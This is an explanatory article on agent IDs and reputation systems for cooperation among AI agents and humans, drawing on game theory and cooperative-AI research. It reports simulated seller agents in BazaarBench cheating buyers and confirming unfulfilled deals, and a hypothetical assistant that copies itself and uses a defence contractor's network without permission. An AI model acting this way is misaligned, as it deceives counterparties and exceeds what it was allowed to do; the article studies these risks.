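# Agent identification and reputation systems for cooperation between AI agents and humans

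## Why strangers need names and records to cooperate

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, negotiating or calling other software, with limited supervision. An identification system gives each agent a lasting name to tell it apart from others. A reputation system collects records or reports of what the agent with that name has done and shows them to whoever is about to deal with it. Human traders have long had both, and sites such as eBay and Amazon depend on them. Researchers in cooperative AI, the field that studies how AI systems and people can improve their joint welfare, want something similar for AI agents, which have begun to trade with parties that neither they nor their users know.

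Suppose a person wants a used camera and sends a purchasing agent to find one. The person is the agent's principal, meaning the one it acts for. The agent finds two sellers, both AI agents it doesn't know, and each asks for $200 in advance. The camera is worth $300 to the buyer and $150 to either seller, who could get that much for it elsewhere. An honest trade leaves the buyer $100 better off and the seller $50 better off. But once the money has arrived, the seller can defect by keeping the camera too. Defection means taking a private gain at the expense of a partner who relied on cooperation. A buyer who expects the seller to defect won't pay, so neither side gains.

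Language-model agents behave this way, at least in simulation. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a second-hand market in which 100 agents trade with each other for fictional users, and ran 20 of those agents on each of five models in turn. Under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers. In 15.4% of the deals the tested sellers had committed to, both sides confirmed completion even though the seller lacked the item or had overstated its condition. When the experimenters told the agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%, and average simulated earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly through sales of goods the sellers never held. The market makes cheating easy because it does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, and buyers cannot inspect shipped goods before they confirm. We can therefore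 infer little about real marketplaces from these percentages, but the incentive is the same as in the camera case.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents sold the real belongings of the company's staff, and no human signed off on the deals. NDTV put the number of participants at 69, all from one San Francisco office, with $100 each to spend. Anyone who failed to hand over the goods would have run into the buyer at work, unlike strangers trading on the internet.

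### From repeated dealings to reputation

Game theorists simplify the camera problem to the donation game, in which one player may pay a cost c to give another player a larger benefit b. Once the buyer has paid, shipping the camera costs the seller c = $150 and gives the buyer b = $300. Considering this decision alone, the seller does better by refusing to ship. But if both players give, each ends up with b − c, which is better than the zero each gets if both refuse.

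When both players choose at once, this is a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, with one point added to each payoff.

If the same two players meet repeatedly, each can make its help depend on what the other did before, which is called direct reciprocity. A harsh version is the "grim trigger" strategy, in which a player cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever. Suppose that players care less about later rounds, so that a point t rounds from now is worth γ^t points today, with γ below 1. Against a grim-trigger player, defecting gains 1 extra point now but loses 2 points in every later round. With these payoffs, defecting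 stops being profitable once γ reaches one third. Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, is more forgiving, and it became famous for its success in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments.

None of this helps the camera buyer, who will probably never meet the seller again. Indirect reciprocity could help: third parties help someone who has helped others and turn away someone who has cheated others. This requires news of past conduct to spread. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer (2015) in which players sit on a social network. If player 1 defects on player 2, player 3 may hear of it from player 2 and defect on player 1, which gives player 1 another reason to cooperate. However, as the model's parameters changed gradually, the group able to sustain cooperation dropped suddenly from all the players to none. How widely the news must spread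 depends on how c compares with b, but some of it has to reach third parties, and it has to be about a particular party.

### Identifier, authentication, reputation

People often confuse identification, authentication and reputation. An identifier specifies which party this is. Authentication establishes whether whoever presents the identifier is entitled to it. Reputation concerns how that party has behaved. For example, a "verified" badge on a seller's profile may mean only that someone checked a document, even though it looks like a judgment of the seller's honesty.

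A useful track record depends on authentication, which in turn depends on an identifier. Suppose one of the camera sellers trades as "Shop 17" and has a hundred past sales. Without an identifier, buyers couldn't link reports of those sales to the shop. With an identifier but no authentication, a cheat could pose as Shop 17, exploit its reputation, and leave the real shop with the complaints. With both but no record of past sales, the buyer would know who is taking the $200 but not whether that seller is likely to send a camera. One of the failures that Wang and colleagues look for in their market is invented reputation, where a trader claims hundreds of glowing reviews that the platform has no record of. To catch this, a buyer has to look up the record under the seller's name instead of relying on the seller's claims.

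Reputation records depend on names, but a name that others can check is useful even if nobody ever rates anyone, because it gives the victim of a fraud someone to pursue. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose agent IDs mainly for this purpose. Like a licence plate, their identifier would mean nothing by itself but could be traced through a registry to a legally responsible person. They also say that it would not give a counterparty all the information needed to decide whether to deal with the agent.

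Reputation also requires a name that is hard to discard. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026), an economic model of sales between software agents, treats this as a design choice. An authenticated identity that follows an agent across platforms makes its past conduct hard to escape, unless the agent can easily get a new identity. The model also predicts that ratings will affect trade more when they are based on verifiable transactions, and that traders will adopt verification first in relationships that are frequent or valuable. These predictions still need to be tested against data from real agent markets.

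### Choosing a partner and deterring a cheat

A reputation can do two jobs, and much of the disagreement over AI agents comes from treating them as one.

A seller's record can inform the buyer's choice. Suppose two sellers each offer a $300 camera for $200, and one has delivered in 95 of its last 100 sales and the other in 60. If the past is a fair guide, the buyer will receive $285 worth of camera on average from the first seller and $180 worth from the second. The buyer can use these figures without knowing what either seller wants, just as they could use failure rates to choose between two brands of battery.

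Reputation can also deter cheating. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a valuable asset that a party puts up as collateral for its good behaviour in brief encounters. A seller who keeps the camera saves $150, while an honest sale earns $50, so cheating loses money if the bad report loses the seller more than three later sales. But this only works if somebody responds to the loss. Bad reviews don't change how a battery performs, for example, but they might lead its manufacturer to improve.

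Whoever responds to an AI agent's reputation could be the agent itself, if it plans ahead and values future sales, or its operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and can change how it works. Whether agents themselves respond should be measured for each agent. Cecilia Tilli includes this among the traits that researchers should evaluate in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. Under "accountability", she asks whether an agent assumes that reputation will matter and whether it can connect an outcome with a decision made long before. She lists separately how steeply an agent discounts future rewards, which is γ in the repeated game. She also warns against reading too much into cooperative behaviour by current language-model agents, because she thinks they are not very strategic, and an agent that fails to notice a chance to cheat looks the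 same as one that declines it.

Another weakness of choosing partners by their record is that it depends on past behavior predicting future behavior. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, doubt that it does for language models. Their example is an agent that books flights for a conference. One time it picks a return flight after the last session, and the next time it picks one on the morning of the final day because that ticket is on sale. They offer this as an illustration, not a measurement. Records are still useful when behavior varies somewhat, since a buyer wants to know that a seller delivers 60 times in 100. They become unreliable if that rate can fall to 20 in 100 without anyone noticing.

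### What changes when the trader is software

An AI agent's behavior depends on its configuration, meaning the model, instructions, tools and memory it runs with. An operator can easily replace any of these overnight and keep the agent's name. Hammond, Chan and colleagues add in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that those who deploy agents might claim to run one kind while using another.

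BazaarBench illustrates how much an agent can change while keeping the same name. The 20 test agents kept their personas, stock and trading history from the market's first 30 days, while the experimenters changed their instructions and, in most runs, their models. Adding adversarial instructions was enough to more than double the share of bad deals. The experiment did not set out to test the value of ratings, but a buyer who studied such an agent's first month would have learned only how it behaved before the changes.

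Reputation is also harder to assign to an AI system than to a human seller, because the system can run as millions of instances, each with its own context and task. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that different people may send out copies of the same agent to act for them. One copy's good conduct may be a reason to trust another if they share a configuration, but much less so if their users have given them different orders. Hadfield and colleagues note that agents can also split into separate versions or merge with other agents, and they want an ID scheme that can handle an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds as well as one that exists for 20 years. A bad record is little punishment for an agent that its operator was going to delete anyway. Deployers can create and destroy agents with little effort, which is one reason Hammond and colleagues expect agents to receive little trust by default.

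The speed of AI agents creates another problem. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. No single restaurant sees anything odd at the time. Similarly, a dishonest seller agent could take money from many buyers before the first one complains, and a reputation system that relies on reviews would not protect any of them.

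Finally, an agent acts for someone else, which makes it harder to tell who is at fault. An agent buying a camera relies on its own estimate of what the camera is worth to its principal, which can be wrong. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), users' losses come from agents' mistakes, not from a conflict of interest between agent and user. In the adversarial runs of BazaarBench, however, the agents were following instructions. A record that contains only "did not deliver" doesn't distinguish a clumsy agent from a dishonest user, though the remedy is a better agent in the first case and a different customer in the second. The problem is harder in a mixed system, where humans and AI agents deal with each other and among themselves, because a buyer may not know whether the other party is a human or an AI agent.

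### How the idea entered cooperative AI

Researchers in multi-agent systems, the older branch of computer science concerned with interacting programs, studied trust and reputation well before language models existed. Dignum and Dignum complain that little of that work has reached the present generation of agents. Their table comparing the older field with today's "agentic AI" lists trust and reputation as "absent" from the latter.

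Dafoe and colleagues brought identification and reputation into the research programme that gave cooperative AI its name. They started with a buyer and a seller who fear each other, and listed reputation alongside contracts, trusted hardware and delegation to a central authority as ways for parties to commit themselves. They asked AI researchers to help design reputation platforms and ways to verify agents' identities, and called for more study of the relative merits of different reputation mechanisms. They also noted that reputation systems on dark-web markets help criminals cooperate.

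Even well-designed agents may still need names and records, because good intentions on both sides do not guarantee cooperation. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two agents provide a service together, and the service is only as good as the weaker contribution. Each agent cares almost entirely about the quality of the service but gets a slight bonus for contributing less than the other. Each therefore does best by going just below the other, and the only equilibrium is the lowest quality available. Conitzer and Oesterheld list repeated play as one remedy, whether or not third parties learn how the agents behaved, but they do not want to rely on it alone because it can fail suddenly. Some of their other remedies are available only to software, such as programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate.

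Hammond and colleagues (2025) list commitment and trust problems among seven risk factors for systems of many AI agents. They recommend giving each agent a unique identifier, which would make reputation systems possible. They prefer this to giving agents stronger powers of commitment, which would also make threats more credible. A party can also earn a reputation for carrying out threats, but they expect this to be less of a problem because the party must accept the losses from carrying them out and then escape punishment. They also think reputation will not work for widely deployed agents unless someone monitors what the agents do, which raises privacy concerns.

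The demand has since reached policy. *Cooperative AI and Governance*, an earlier post from the Cooperative AI Foundation, listed IDs for AI agents among the things that might make multi-agent systems governable. In 2026 the foundation and the Brookings Institution held a workshop in Paris which, according to the foundation's *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), brought together 40 experts from governance, policy, ethics, law and technical research. The resulting governance memo, announced on 2 September 2026 in the foundation's *New Memo*, has five headings for action: identify, evaluate, monitor, report and incentivise. Under "identify", the memo calls for standardised agent IDs, model registries and supporting infrastructure, so that people can trace a harm to whoever is responsible and hold them accountable. Reputation is not one of the five headings, although standardised IDs would supply the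 names that a reputation system needs.

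## How a public record makes cooperation pay

When other buyers can learn how a seller behaved, the seller has to weigh what it saves by cheating against the cooperation it will lose later. In the donation game, where a donor gives up c so that a recipient gains b, this balance depends on q, the chance that a player knows its current partner's reputation. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) showed in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* that cooperation among strangers can last only if q is greater than c/b.

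A short calculation leads to the same condition. Suppose each player has one chance to give and one to receive per round, with different partners, and that cooperators help unless they know the recipient is a defector. A cooperator loses c by giving and gains b by receiving, so it ends the round with b − c. A lone defector never gives, but a share q of its potential helpers know it is a defector and refuse to help, so it earns b(1 − q) on average. A cooperator does better than the defector when b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b.

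With b = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator earns 2. A defector earns less than that if q is 0.5 (1.5) and more if q is 0.2 (2.4). The two earn the same when q is one third, which is also the value γ had to reach in the repeated game with these payoffs, because both thresholds equal c/b. At the camera's prices, c/b is 150/300, so more than half of a trader's later partners would have to know its record for cooperation to be the better choice.

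Nowak and Sigmund compare their result to Hamilton's rule in evolutionary biology, which says that helping a relative can evolve if the degree of relatedness exceeds c/b. Their result replaces relatedness with acquaintance.

### How many rounds, and how many people who check

The inequality q > c/b is necessary but not sufficient. The calculation behind it assumes that nearly everyone else acts on reputations and that the game lasts long enough for a bad reputation to hurt. Nowak and Sigmund dropped both assumptions in a model with two types of player. Defectors never help, while discriminators help anyone, including strangers, unless they know that player refused to help the last time. Each type becomes more or less common from one generation to the next depending on how much it earns. A population of AI agents would change in a similar way if operators copied whichever configuration made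 the most money.

Even when almost everyone is a discriminator, defectors stay out only if the average number of rounds exceeds (bq + c)/(bq − c). For b = 3 and c = 1, that threshold is 2 rounds if everyone knows everyone's record, 5 if q is 0.5, and 11 if q is 0.4. Defectors also take over if discriminators fall below a minimum share of the population. With an average of ten rounds, by the model's equations, that minimum is about 41% when q is 1 and about 81% when q is 0.5. A market with good records can therefore still fail because too few traders consult them.

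Group size also matters if participants learn about each other's acts only by observing them. In one set of simulations, with b = 1 and c = 0.1, about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act and told no one else. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population over time in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Ten onlookers are half of the smallest group but a tenth of the largest. Anyone can still look up a public record as a market grows, which is an argument for a register over word of mouth.

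Cooperation in these simulations also tended to collapse and recover in cycles. When almost everyone discriminates, there are hardly any defectors to refuse, so players who help everybody earn as much as discriminators and can become more common by chance. Defectors then return and exploit these unconditional helpers until discriminators spread again. Cooperation lasted much longer in the runs without unconditional helpers. An AI agent that deals with every counterparty regardless of its record would be an unconditional helper, and would make it easier for defectors to succeed.

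### Why a simple score defeats itself

Observers use an assessment rule to decide whether an action earns a good or a bad reputation. The simplest is image scoring, which Nowak and Sigmund used in their simulations. Helping raises a player's score by one point and refusing lowers it by one, no matter who the recipient is.

The rule deters defection only if players refuse to help defectors, but it lowers the score of anyone who refuses. Suppose that Dan, a known defector, asks Ann for help. If she refuses, she saves c = 1, but her score falls and the next player may refuse her, in which case she loses b = 3. If she helps Dan, she keeps her good score. Helping him is therefore in her interest, and if everyone in her position does the same, Dan's bad record does him no harm.

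Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged that refusing to help low scorers lowers a player's own score. They also simulated players who could help either because the recipient's score was high enough or because their own was too low. Players still helped in between 70% and 80% of encounters, but unconditional defection became the most common single strategy because players who needed to repair their scores were helping defectors.

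Honest mistakes can also spread refusals among people who never meant to cheat. If Ann means to ship a camera but fails, Bob refuses to deal with her. Carol sees only that Bob refused someone, so she refuses to deal with him. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theorists, including Leimar and Hammerstein, found that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable once players sometimes fail to give the help they intended.

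### Rules that allow a justified refusal

Observers can avoid punishing Ann if they consider whom she refused. Under the "standing" rule, which goes back to a 1986 book by the economist Robert Sugden, a refusal counts against a player only if the recipient had a good reputation. Under a stricter rule, stern judging, helping a recipient with a bad reputation also counts against a player. The table compares image scoring, the simplest version of standing, and stern judging.

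| Donor's action | Recipient's reputation | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refuses | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helps | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refuses | Bad | Bad | Good | Good |

Image scoring is a first-order rule: observers need to know only what the donor did. Simple standing and stern judging are second-order rules, which also require the recipient's reputation at the time. Third-order rules add the donor's own previous reputation. If reputations can only be good or bad, there are 4,096 ways to combine a third-order assessment rule with a rule for whom to help. Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004, 2006) searched for combinations that sustain cooperation and keep out defectors, and found eight, known as the "leading eight". These include simple standing and stern judging but not image scoring.

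*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) describes what the eight norms have in common. Good players help each other and keep their good reputations by doing so. Anyone who refuses to help a good player becomes bad, but a good player can refuse to help a bad one without losing that reputation. A bad player can become good again by helping a good one. The norms differ on whether a good player may help a bad one, and on what should happen when two bad players meet.

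These rules can sustain cooperation despite many wrong verdicts if everyone sees the same verdict. Under simple standing and stern judging, a player's next action as a donor overwrites its old reputation, so a good reputation is worth exactly one extra benefit b. If a share μ of verdicts are wrong, helping a good recipient instead of refusing raises the donor's chance of a good verdict by 1 − 2μ, and helping is the better choice when (1 − 2μ)b > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation is stable as long as fewer than a third of verdicts are wrong.

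Glynatsi and colleagues extend the condition to two other kinds of error. A player who intends to help fails with probability μₑ, and a defector passes off a refusal as help with probability ε. Simple standing and stern judging are then stable if b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)]. If each error occurs 10% of the time, b must be at least 1.54 times c, whereas without errors it only has to exceed c. The formula applies to populations that already follow the rule and can't be used to predict whether a population of defectors would ever adopt it.

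### When observers disagree

Glynatsi and colleagues, like Ohtsuki and Iwasa before them, assume that everyone holds the same opinion of each player. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* likens this to a central authority that notes everyone's behaviour and assigns reputations. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) dropped this assumption in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, so players can disagree about someone's reputation.

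In Hilbe and colleagues' model, each player keeps a private list of who is good and who is bad. The donor and recipient always learn what the donor did, and every other player learns it with probability q. Each observer may independently mistake help for refusal or refusal for help. The main simulations had 50 players, with q = 0.9, a 5% chance of misreading each observed action, b = 5 and c = 1. Hilbe and colleagues tested each of the leading eight strategies in a separate simulation, where players could follow that strategy, help everyone or help nobody. Players tended to copy those who earned more.

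Five of the eight rules failed to support cooperation. With simple standing, stern judging and two similar rules, the population consisted of defectors more than 99% of the time. A harsher rule, "judging", survived half the time, but only because its followers came to see everyone as bad and helped nobody. Two other rules were in use less than a third of the time because they gave way to unconditional helpers and then to defectors. Only "consistent standing" did well, at 89%.

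Stern judging fails because it spreads disagreements from one player to the next. Suppose Alice thinks Xavier is good and Bob thinks he is bad. If Yves helps Xavier, Alice approves of Yves and Bob condemns him for helping a bad player. If Yves refuses, Alice condemns him and Bob approves. Either way, they now disagree about Yves too, and they will then disagree about anyone who deals with him. In the simulations, followers of stern judging ended up assigning reputations at random.

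Simple standing can stop such a disagreement, since both observers approve if Yves helps Xavier. But under this rule, any refusal to help a bad player also counts as good, so defectors can earn good reputations by refusing to help each other. When Hilbe and colleagues divided a population equally among followers of the rule, unconditional helpers and defectors, the followers considered 31% of the defectors good. Defectors earn good reputations more easily as their share of the population grows. Consistent standing closes this loophole by requiring a bad player who meets another bad player to help in order to become good.

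Even consistent standing rarely brought the average cooperation rate above 65%. Its followers eventually recover from a single disagreement, but they can take so long that new errors occur first. In a population where everyone followed it, cooperation fell below 70% once observers misread more than 5% of actions, even though they saw every action. It might also do worse against a wider range of rival strategies, since Hilbe and colleagues found that strategies differing from it in only one detail may displace it.

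### Restoring agreement

Errors do far less damage when all players share them. Under stern judging, misreading an action always reverses the verdict, so the 5% error rate in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations can be used in the formula from Glynatsi and colleagues. If all players share each mistaken verdict, the formula shows that stern judging is stable whenever b is more than 1.11 times c. In the simulations, where players formed their verdicts separately, stern judging sustained no cooperation even with b at five times c. The two models differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that designers should care at least as much about agreement as about accuracy.

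Gossip may create some of that agreement. Unlike real people, the players in Hilbe and colleagues' model never talk to each other. Hilbe and colleagues cite an experiment by Sommerfeld and colleagues (2007) on how gossip can change people's beliefs and align their behaviour even when they have all witnessed the same event. They suggest that rules which fail under private opinions may sustain full cooperation if people share and discuss what they know. *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018), a news report, mentions early numerical evidence from the team that communication reduces errors and increases cooperation, but gives no figures.

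Theorists have since studied agreement itself, in papers such as *We both think you did wrong* (2023) and *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024). Another approach is to replace the two labels with a finer scale, which can keep cooperation stable when information is imperfect, according to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*.

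A public list of transactions would not by itself make everyone agree on who behaved well. Hilbe and colleagues point out that users of online platforms often see the same information but weigh parts of it differently. Standard models assume that everyone judges conduct by the same rule, yet *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* notes that people in experiments use different ones. A platform can settle these disagreements by publishing a verdict alongside the facts. It then decides for everyone what counts as a justified refusal, and any bias in its rule affects every trader.

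### Agents that have to learn to use reputations

The models described so far give players a ready-made strategy for using reputations. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) tested whether software agents would discover one by trial and error. The agents used Q-learning, a basic method in which an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action earns in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries one at random. Here the situation was the partner's reputation, a 1 or a 0, and the actions were to cooperate or defect.

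Ten agents met in random pairs, 200 times per episode, for 10,000 episodes. A central system applied stern judging to every encounter, with an error rate of one in a thousand. The agents cooperated only about 40% of the time when b was ten times c. When b was five times c, they did no better than under a rule that gave every agent a bad reputation. Evolutionary models, in which agents copy successful peers, predict 70% to 75% cooperation at that ratio.

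The failure occurs because a good reputation is worthless if nobody considers reputations when deciding whether to cooperate, so agents have no reason to earn one. Everyone defecting therefore remains an equilibrium even with a good record system. The system adds a better equilibrium but does not make agents switch to it. The agents also have to agree on what the labels mean, since helping only partners marked 0 works as well as helping only partners marked 1, provided everyone does the same.

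Anastassacos and colleagues tried two additions, keeping b at five times c. One was a group of agents with a fixed strategy of helping only partners with a good reputation. When these agents made up 20% of the population, the learners shifted abruptly to cooperation and adopted the same strategy. The fixed agents limited how much the others could gain by defecting and showed them which label to reward.

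The other addition was an "introspective" reward. Each agent was rewarded for both its actual payoff and what it would have earned against a copy of itself. This made cooperation more attractive, because two copies that both defect earn nothing. On its own, the introspective reward raised cooperation to 75% at most, partly because agents sometimes split into two camps, one helping partners marked 1 and the other helping partners marked 0. With both additions, cooperation reached at least 90% in a population with only 5% fixed agents.

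The task became much harder when the agents also had to assign the reputations. After each encounter, a randomly chosen agent judged the two players but got no reward for judging well. Without help, the learners soon defected all the time, and the reputations stopped carrying information. When half of the population were fixed agents, the rest cooperated only 30% of the time. Adding the introspective reward raised cooperation to 80%, and in about three quarters of cases the agents settled on image scoring. Anastassacos and colleagues consider this outcome stable, but because half the agents were fixed, the result is weak evidence about whether image scoring would survive in an open market.

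These learners began with no idea what a reputation was. Language-model agents have learned from human text what a good rating means, so they may agree on the labels more easily, but experiments need to test whether they act on them. In a mixed system, humans or carefully tested agents who insist on a good record might also serve as the fixed agents. But operators can't count on agents to start using a reputation system just because it exists.

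### What a real system would need

The most basic requirement is that enough of an agent's partners can find out what it did. How many is enough depends on c/b, the ratio of what cheating saves the agent to what cooperation is worth to its partner. If cheating saves a seller $10 on something worth $100 to the buyer, c/b is 0.1 and an incomplete record may be enough. If it saves $90, more than nine in ten partners must know. The record must also include the other party's reputation at the time, or observers can't tell a justified refusal from a selfish one.

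The people and agents who read the record must also judge it in roughly the same way, and enough of them must act on it. If most buyers ignored the record, an agent would have no reason to earn a good reputation, just as the learners in the 2021 experiment had none.

Identity also has to persist, because q is the chance of knowing a particular party's record. Discriminators in Nowak and Sigmund's model help strangers, so a defector with a new name passes for an honest newcomer. If b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.5, cheating is normally unprofitable. But if a defector can use a fresh name in 40% of its dealings, partners recognise it only 30% of the time, and it earns 2.1, slightly more than a cooperator's 2. One response is to make new names costly.

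Finally, the agent needs enough future dealings for its reputation to be worth protecting. If its operator creates it for a single errand, a record would deter bad behavior only if it were attached to something that lasts longer, such as the operator.

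## What an agent ID contains and what it refers to

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent ID as having two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance, roughly a single chat session. The attributes are any information that could matter to someone dealing with that instance. They can cover its behaviour (such as past incidents), its properties (such as test results), its context (such as its instructions and memory) and its relationships to other instances, including any it created.

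Existing labels don't identify an individual agent across services. A user account doesn't distinguish between two agents that work for the same person, and an access token for one service can't be used to link an agent's conduct there with its conduct elsewhere. A system card, the document in which a developer describes a system's tests and limits, applies to every copy of the system.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) calls the attached information an "agent card" and suggests fields for the underlying system, the particular instance, and the people and companies behind it. Some fields would be hard to fill in. For example, the card would give both the goal the user set and the goal the agent appears to be pursuing, and someone would have to infer the second from the agent's behaviour.

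*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates an agent's ID from two things the ID can point to. Identity binding links the agent to a legal person or company, and certification backs a claim about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent can therefore have an ID without its owner's name becoming public.

Designers must also choose who sees each attribute. A buyer might want to read a seller agent's instructions to check for tampering, but the same text could reveal private details or the lowest price the seller would accept. Chan and colleagues suggest showing different attributes to different parties, though they admit it is hard to stop those parties from sharing what they see.

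They also want the buyer to be able to verify that nobody altered the ID, that its stated author wrote it and that it belongs to this instance. Even an ID that passes these checks can contain errors. For example, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. Certificates can also mislead. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

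### One seller's ID, from purchase to complaint

Suppose Shop 17, the camera seller with a hundred past sales, uses an agent with the ID below. The entries are invented, but most of the fields come from the two 2024 papers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | camera-seller-2.1:8f3c |
| Underlying system | Model version of 1 September, with a link to its system card |
| Task and tools | Sells used cameras; can list goods, take payments and book couriers |
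| Permissions | Sales up to $500; refunds only with the owner's approval |
| Memory and lifetime | Keeps its sales history; no end date |
| Operator | Harbour Agents, which runs 40 shops with the same model, instructions and tools |
| Principal | The shop's owner, whose name a registry holds |
| Certification | On 1 October, an auditor found no hidden instructions from attackers |
| Relationships | Starts a helper agent for each courier booking |
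| Past incidents | 2 late deliveries in 100 sales |

The part of the identifier before the colon is the same for every instance of the system, and the part after it is unique to this instance.

On 4 October, a buyer's agent finds a camera for $200. It asks for the seller's ID, checks that the price is within the $500 limit and reads the incident record. The payment service also asks for the ID and stores it with the transaction. Chan and colleagues think a bank in this position should show the ID to the other party. The buyer could then check that the agent taking the money is the one that offered the camera.

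The camera never arrives, and after two weeks the buyer's agent files a report under the seller's identifier. Harbour Agents checks its activity logs and finds that the agent had sold the same camera to someone else an hour earlier. An update that the company installed on 2 October had switched off the stock check. The company refunds the buyer, and the record gains an entry like this:

*4 October: 8f3c, running camera-seller-2.1, took $200 for a camera it had already sold. The operator confirmed the report on 20 October and refunded the buyer. Cause: the operator's update of 2 October disabled the stock check.*

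Besides "did not deliver", the entry records a confirmation and a refund, and both affect how a buyer should read it. Confirmation matters because agents may become good at writing convincing false reports, a risk that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* raises for any reporting system. The refund undid the buyer's payment. The same paper recommends standard ways to undo agents' actions, but warns that people may supervise their agents less if someone else bears the consequences of mistakes.

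### Whose record should the failure go on?

The failure could count against the instance, the model version, the configured agent, the operator or the principal. This choice determines what later buyers can learn from the failure and who loses business.

A mark against the instance gives buyers information about this one copy. Chan and colleagues focus on instances because an attacker may hijack one copy of a system, or one may malfunction, while the others work normally. The mark is a weak penalty, though, because a user can get a new ID by starting a new chat. Under their scheme, an instance that a user saves and reloads would keep its ID, and two branches of one conversation would get separate IDs linked to their common ancestor. But a user could avoid the link by pasting the old conversation into a new instance. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with a database of incidents for the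 whole system, and adding records for single instances if instances begin to last longer.

A mark against the model version is useful if all its copies share a fault. If a model tends to promise one item to several buyers, as all five models did in the BazaarBench market, a buyer should know this whichever shop uses the model. The penalty reaches the developer, who may be able to fix the fault, but it also hurts every honest shop that uses the model. A record this broad can also hide a cheat. Suppose 10,000 shops use a model and make 100 sales each, and one shop never delivers. That shop's record shows a failure rate of 100%, while the model's record shows one failure in 10,000 sales.

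A mark against the configured agent is the best predictor of how Shop 17's next sale will go, because the fault was in the configuration. If Harbour Agents sent the same update to its other 39 shops, their buyers need the warning too. The mark mainly penalizes Harbour Agents and the shop owners who rely on the company. But once the company restores the stock check, the entry describes a configuration that is no longer in use.

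It is also unclear how much an agent has to change before it counts as a new one. If every edit created a new identity, an operator could escape a bad record by changing a comma, but if no edit did, an agent would keep its good record after a harmful update, as happened here. Chan and colleagues would issue a new system identifier after a change of model or after fine-tuning (further training), but their list of cases does not include an operator switching off a safeguard. Enforcing any such rule would require configuration binding, a technical link between the identifier and the system that is running.

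If the mark is recorded against Harbour Agents, buyers can use it to judge how carefully the company tests its updates and handles complaints. The company can respond to the penalty, and a registered company is harder to replace than a chat session. However, buyers might also avoid a bookshop that the company runs on entirely different software.

A mark against the principal, the shop's owner, would help predict what she will ask of her agents, whatever software she uses. That would be the right choice if she had told the agent to sell the camera twice. But she did nothing wrong, and the mark would stay on her record even if she moved to a more careful operator. *AI Agents are not ready*, a paper on agency law, argues that trainers, hosts, application developers and users jointly shape an agent's behaviour, so a record kept on only one of them will often blame the wrong party.

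### Narrow and broad names

A seller can easily discard a narrow name, but under a broad name many owners share the blame for what one of them does. In the camera example, a seller who keeps the camera gains $150, and each lost sale costs a shop $50. If the owner of Shop 17 cheats under a name she uses only once, she loses no later sales. If the complaint counts against Harbour Agents instead, and each of its 40 shops loses one sale, the other 39 owners lose a total of $1,950, while the owner who cheated loses $50 and is still $100 ahead. Complaints against a broad name can therefore hurt a group heavily without deterring the member who cheated, unless the operator identifies and removes her.

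In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe a similar problem in law. They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each AI action to a human principal so that courts can hold people responsible, from "thick" identity, which separates AI agents from each other as lasting units with coherent goals. They consider thin identity insufficient because agents will make many decisions that no human reviews, and because penalizing the wrong AI doesn't deter the one that acted. In their fictional example, an assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection and brings in other companies' agents. The house ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission, and it is hard to tell how many agents were involved or which one was responsible.

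Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold money and computing power, and its actions would have legal effect only if they carried its digital certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs in charge to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, since others might waste the assets, and they expect badly run A-corps to go out of business. A record attached to an A-corp would then describe a fairly stable decision-maker with something to lose. This would require agents to pursue lasting goals and legislatures to create the entity. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's Congress is considering such a bill, and they warn that people could use legal personhood for agents to escape liability.

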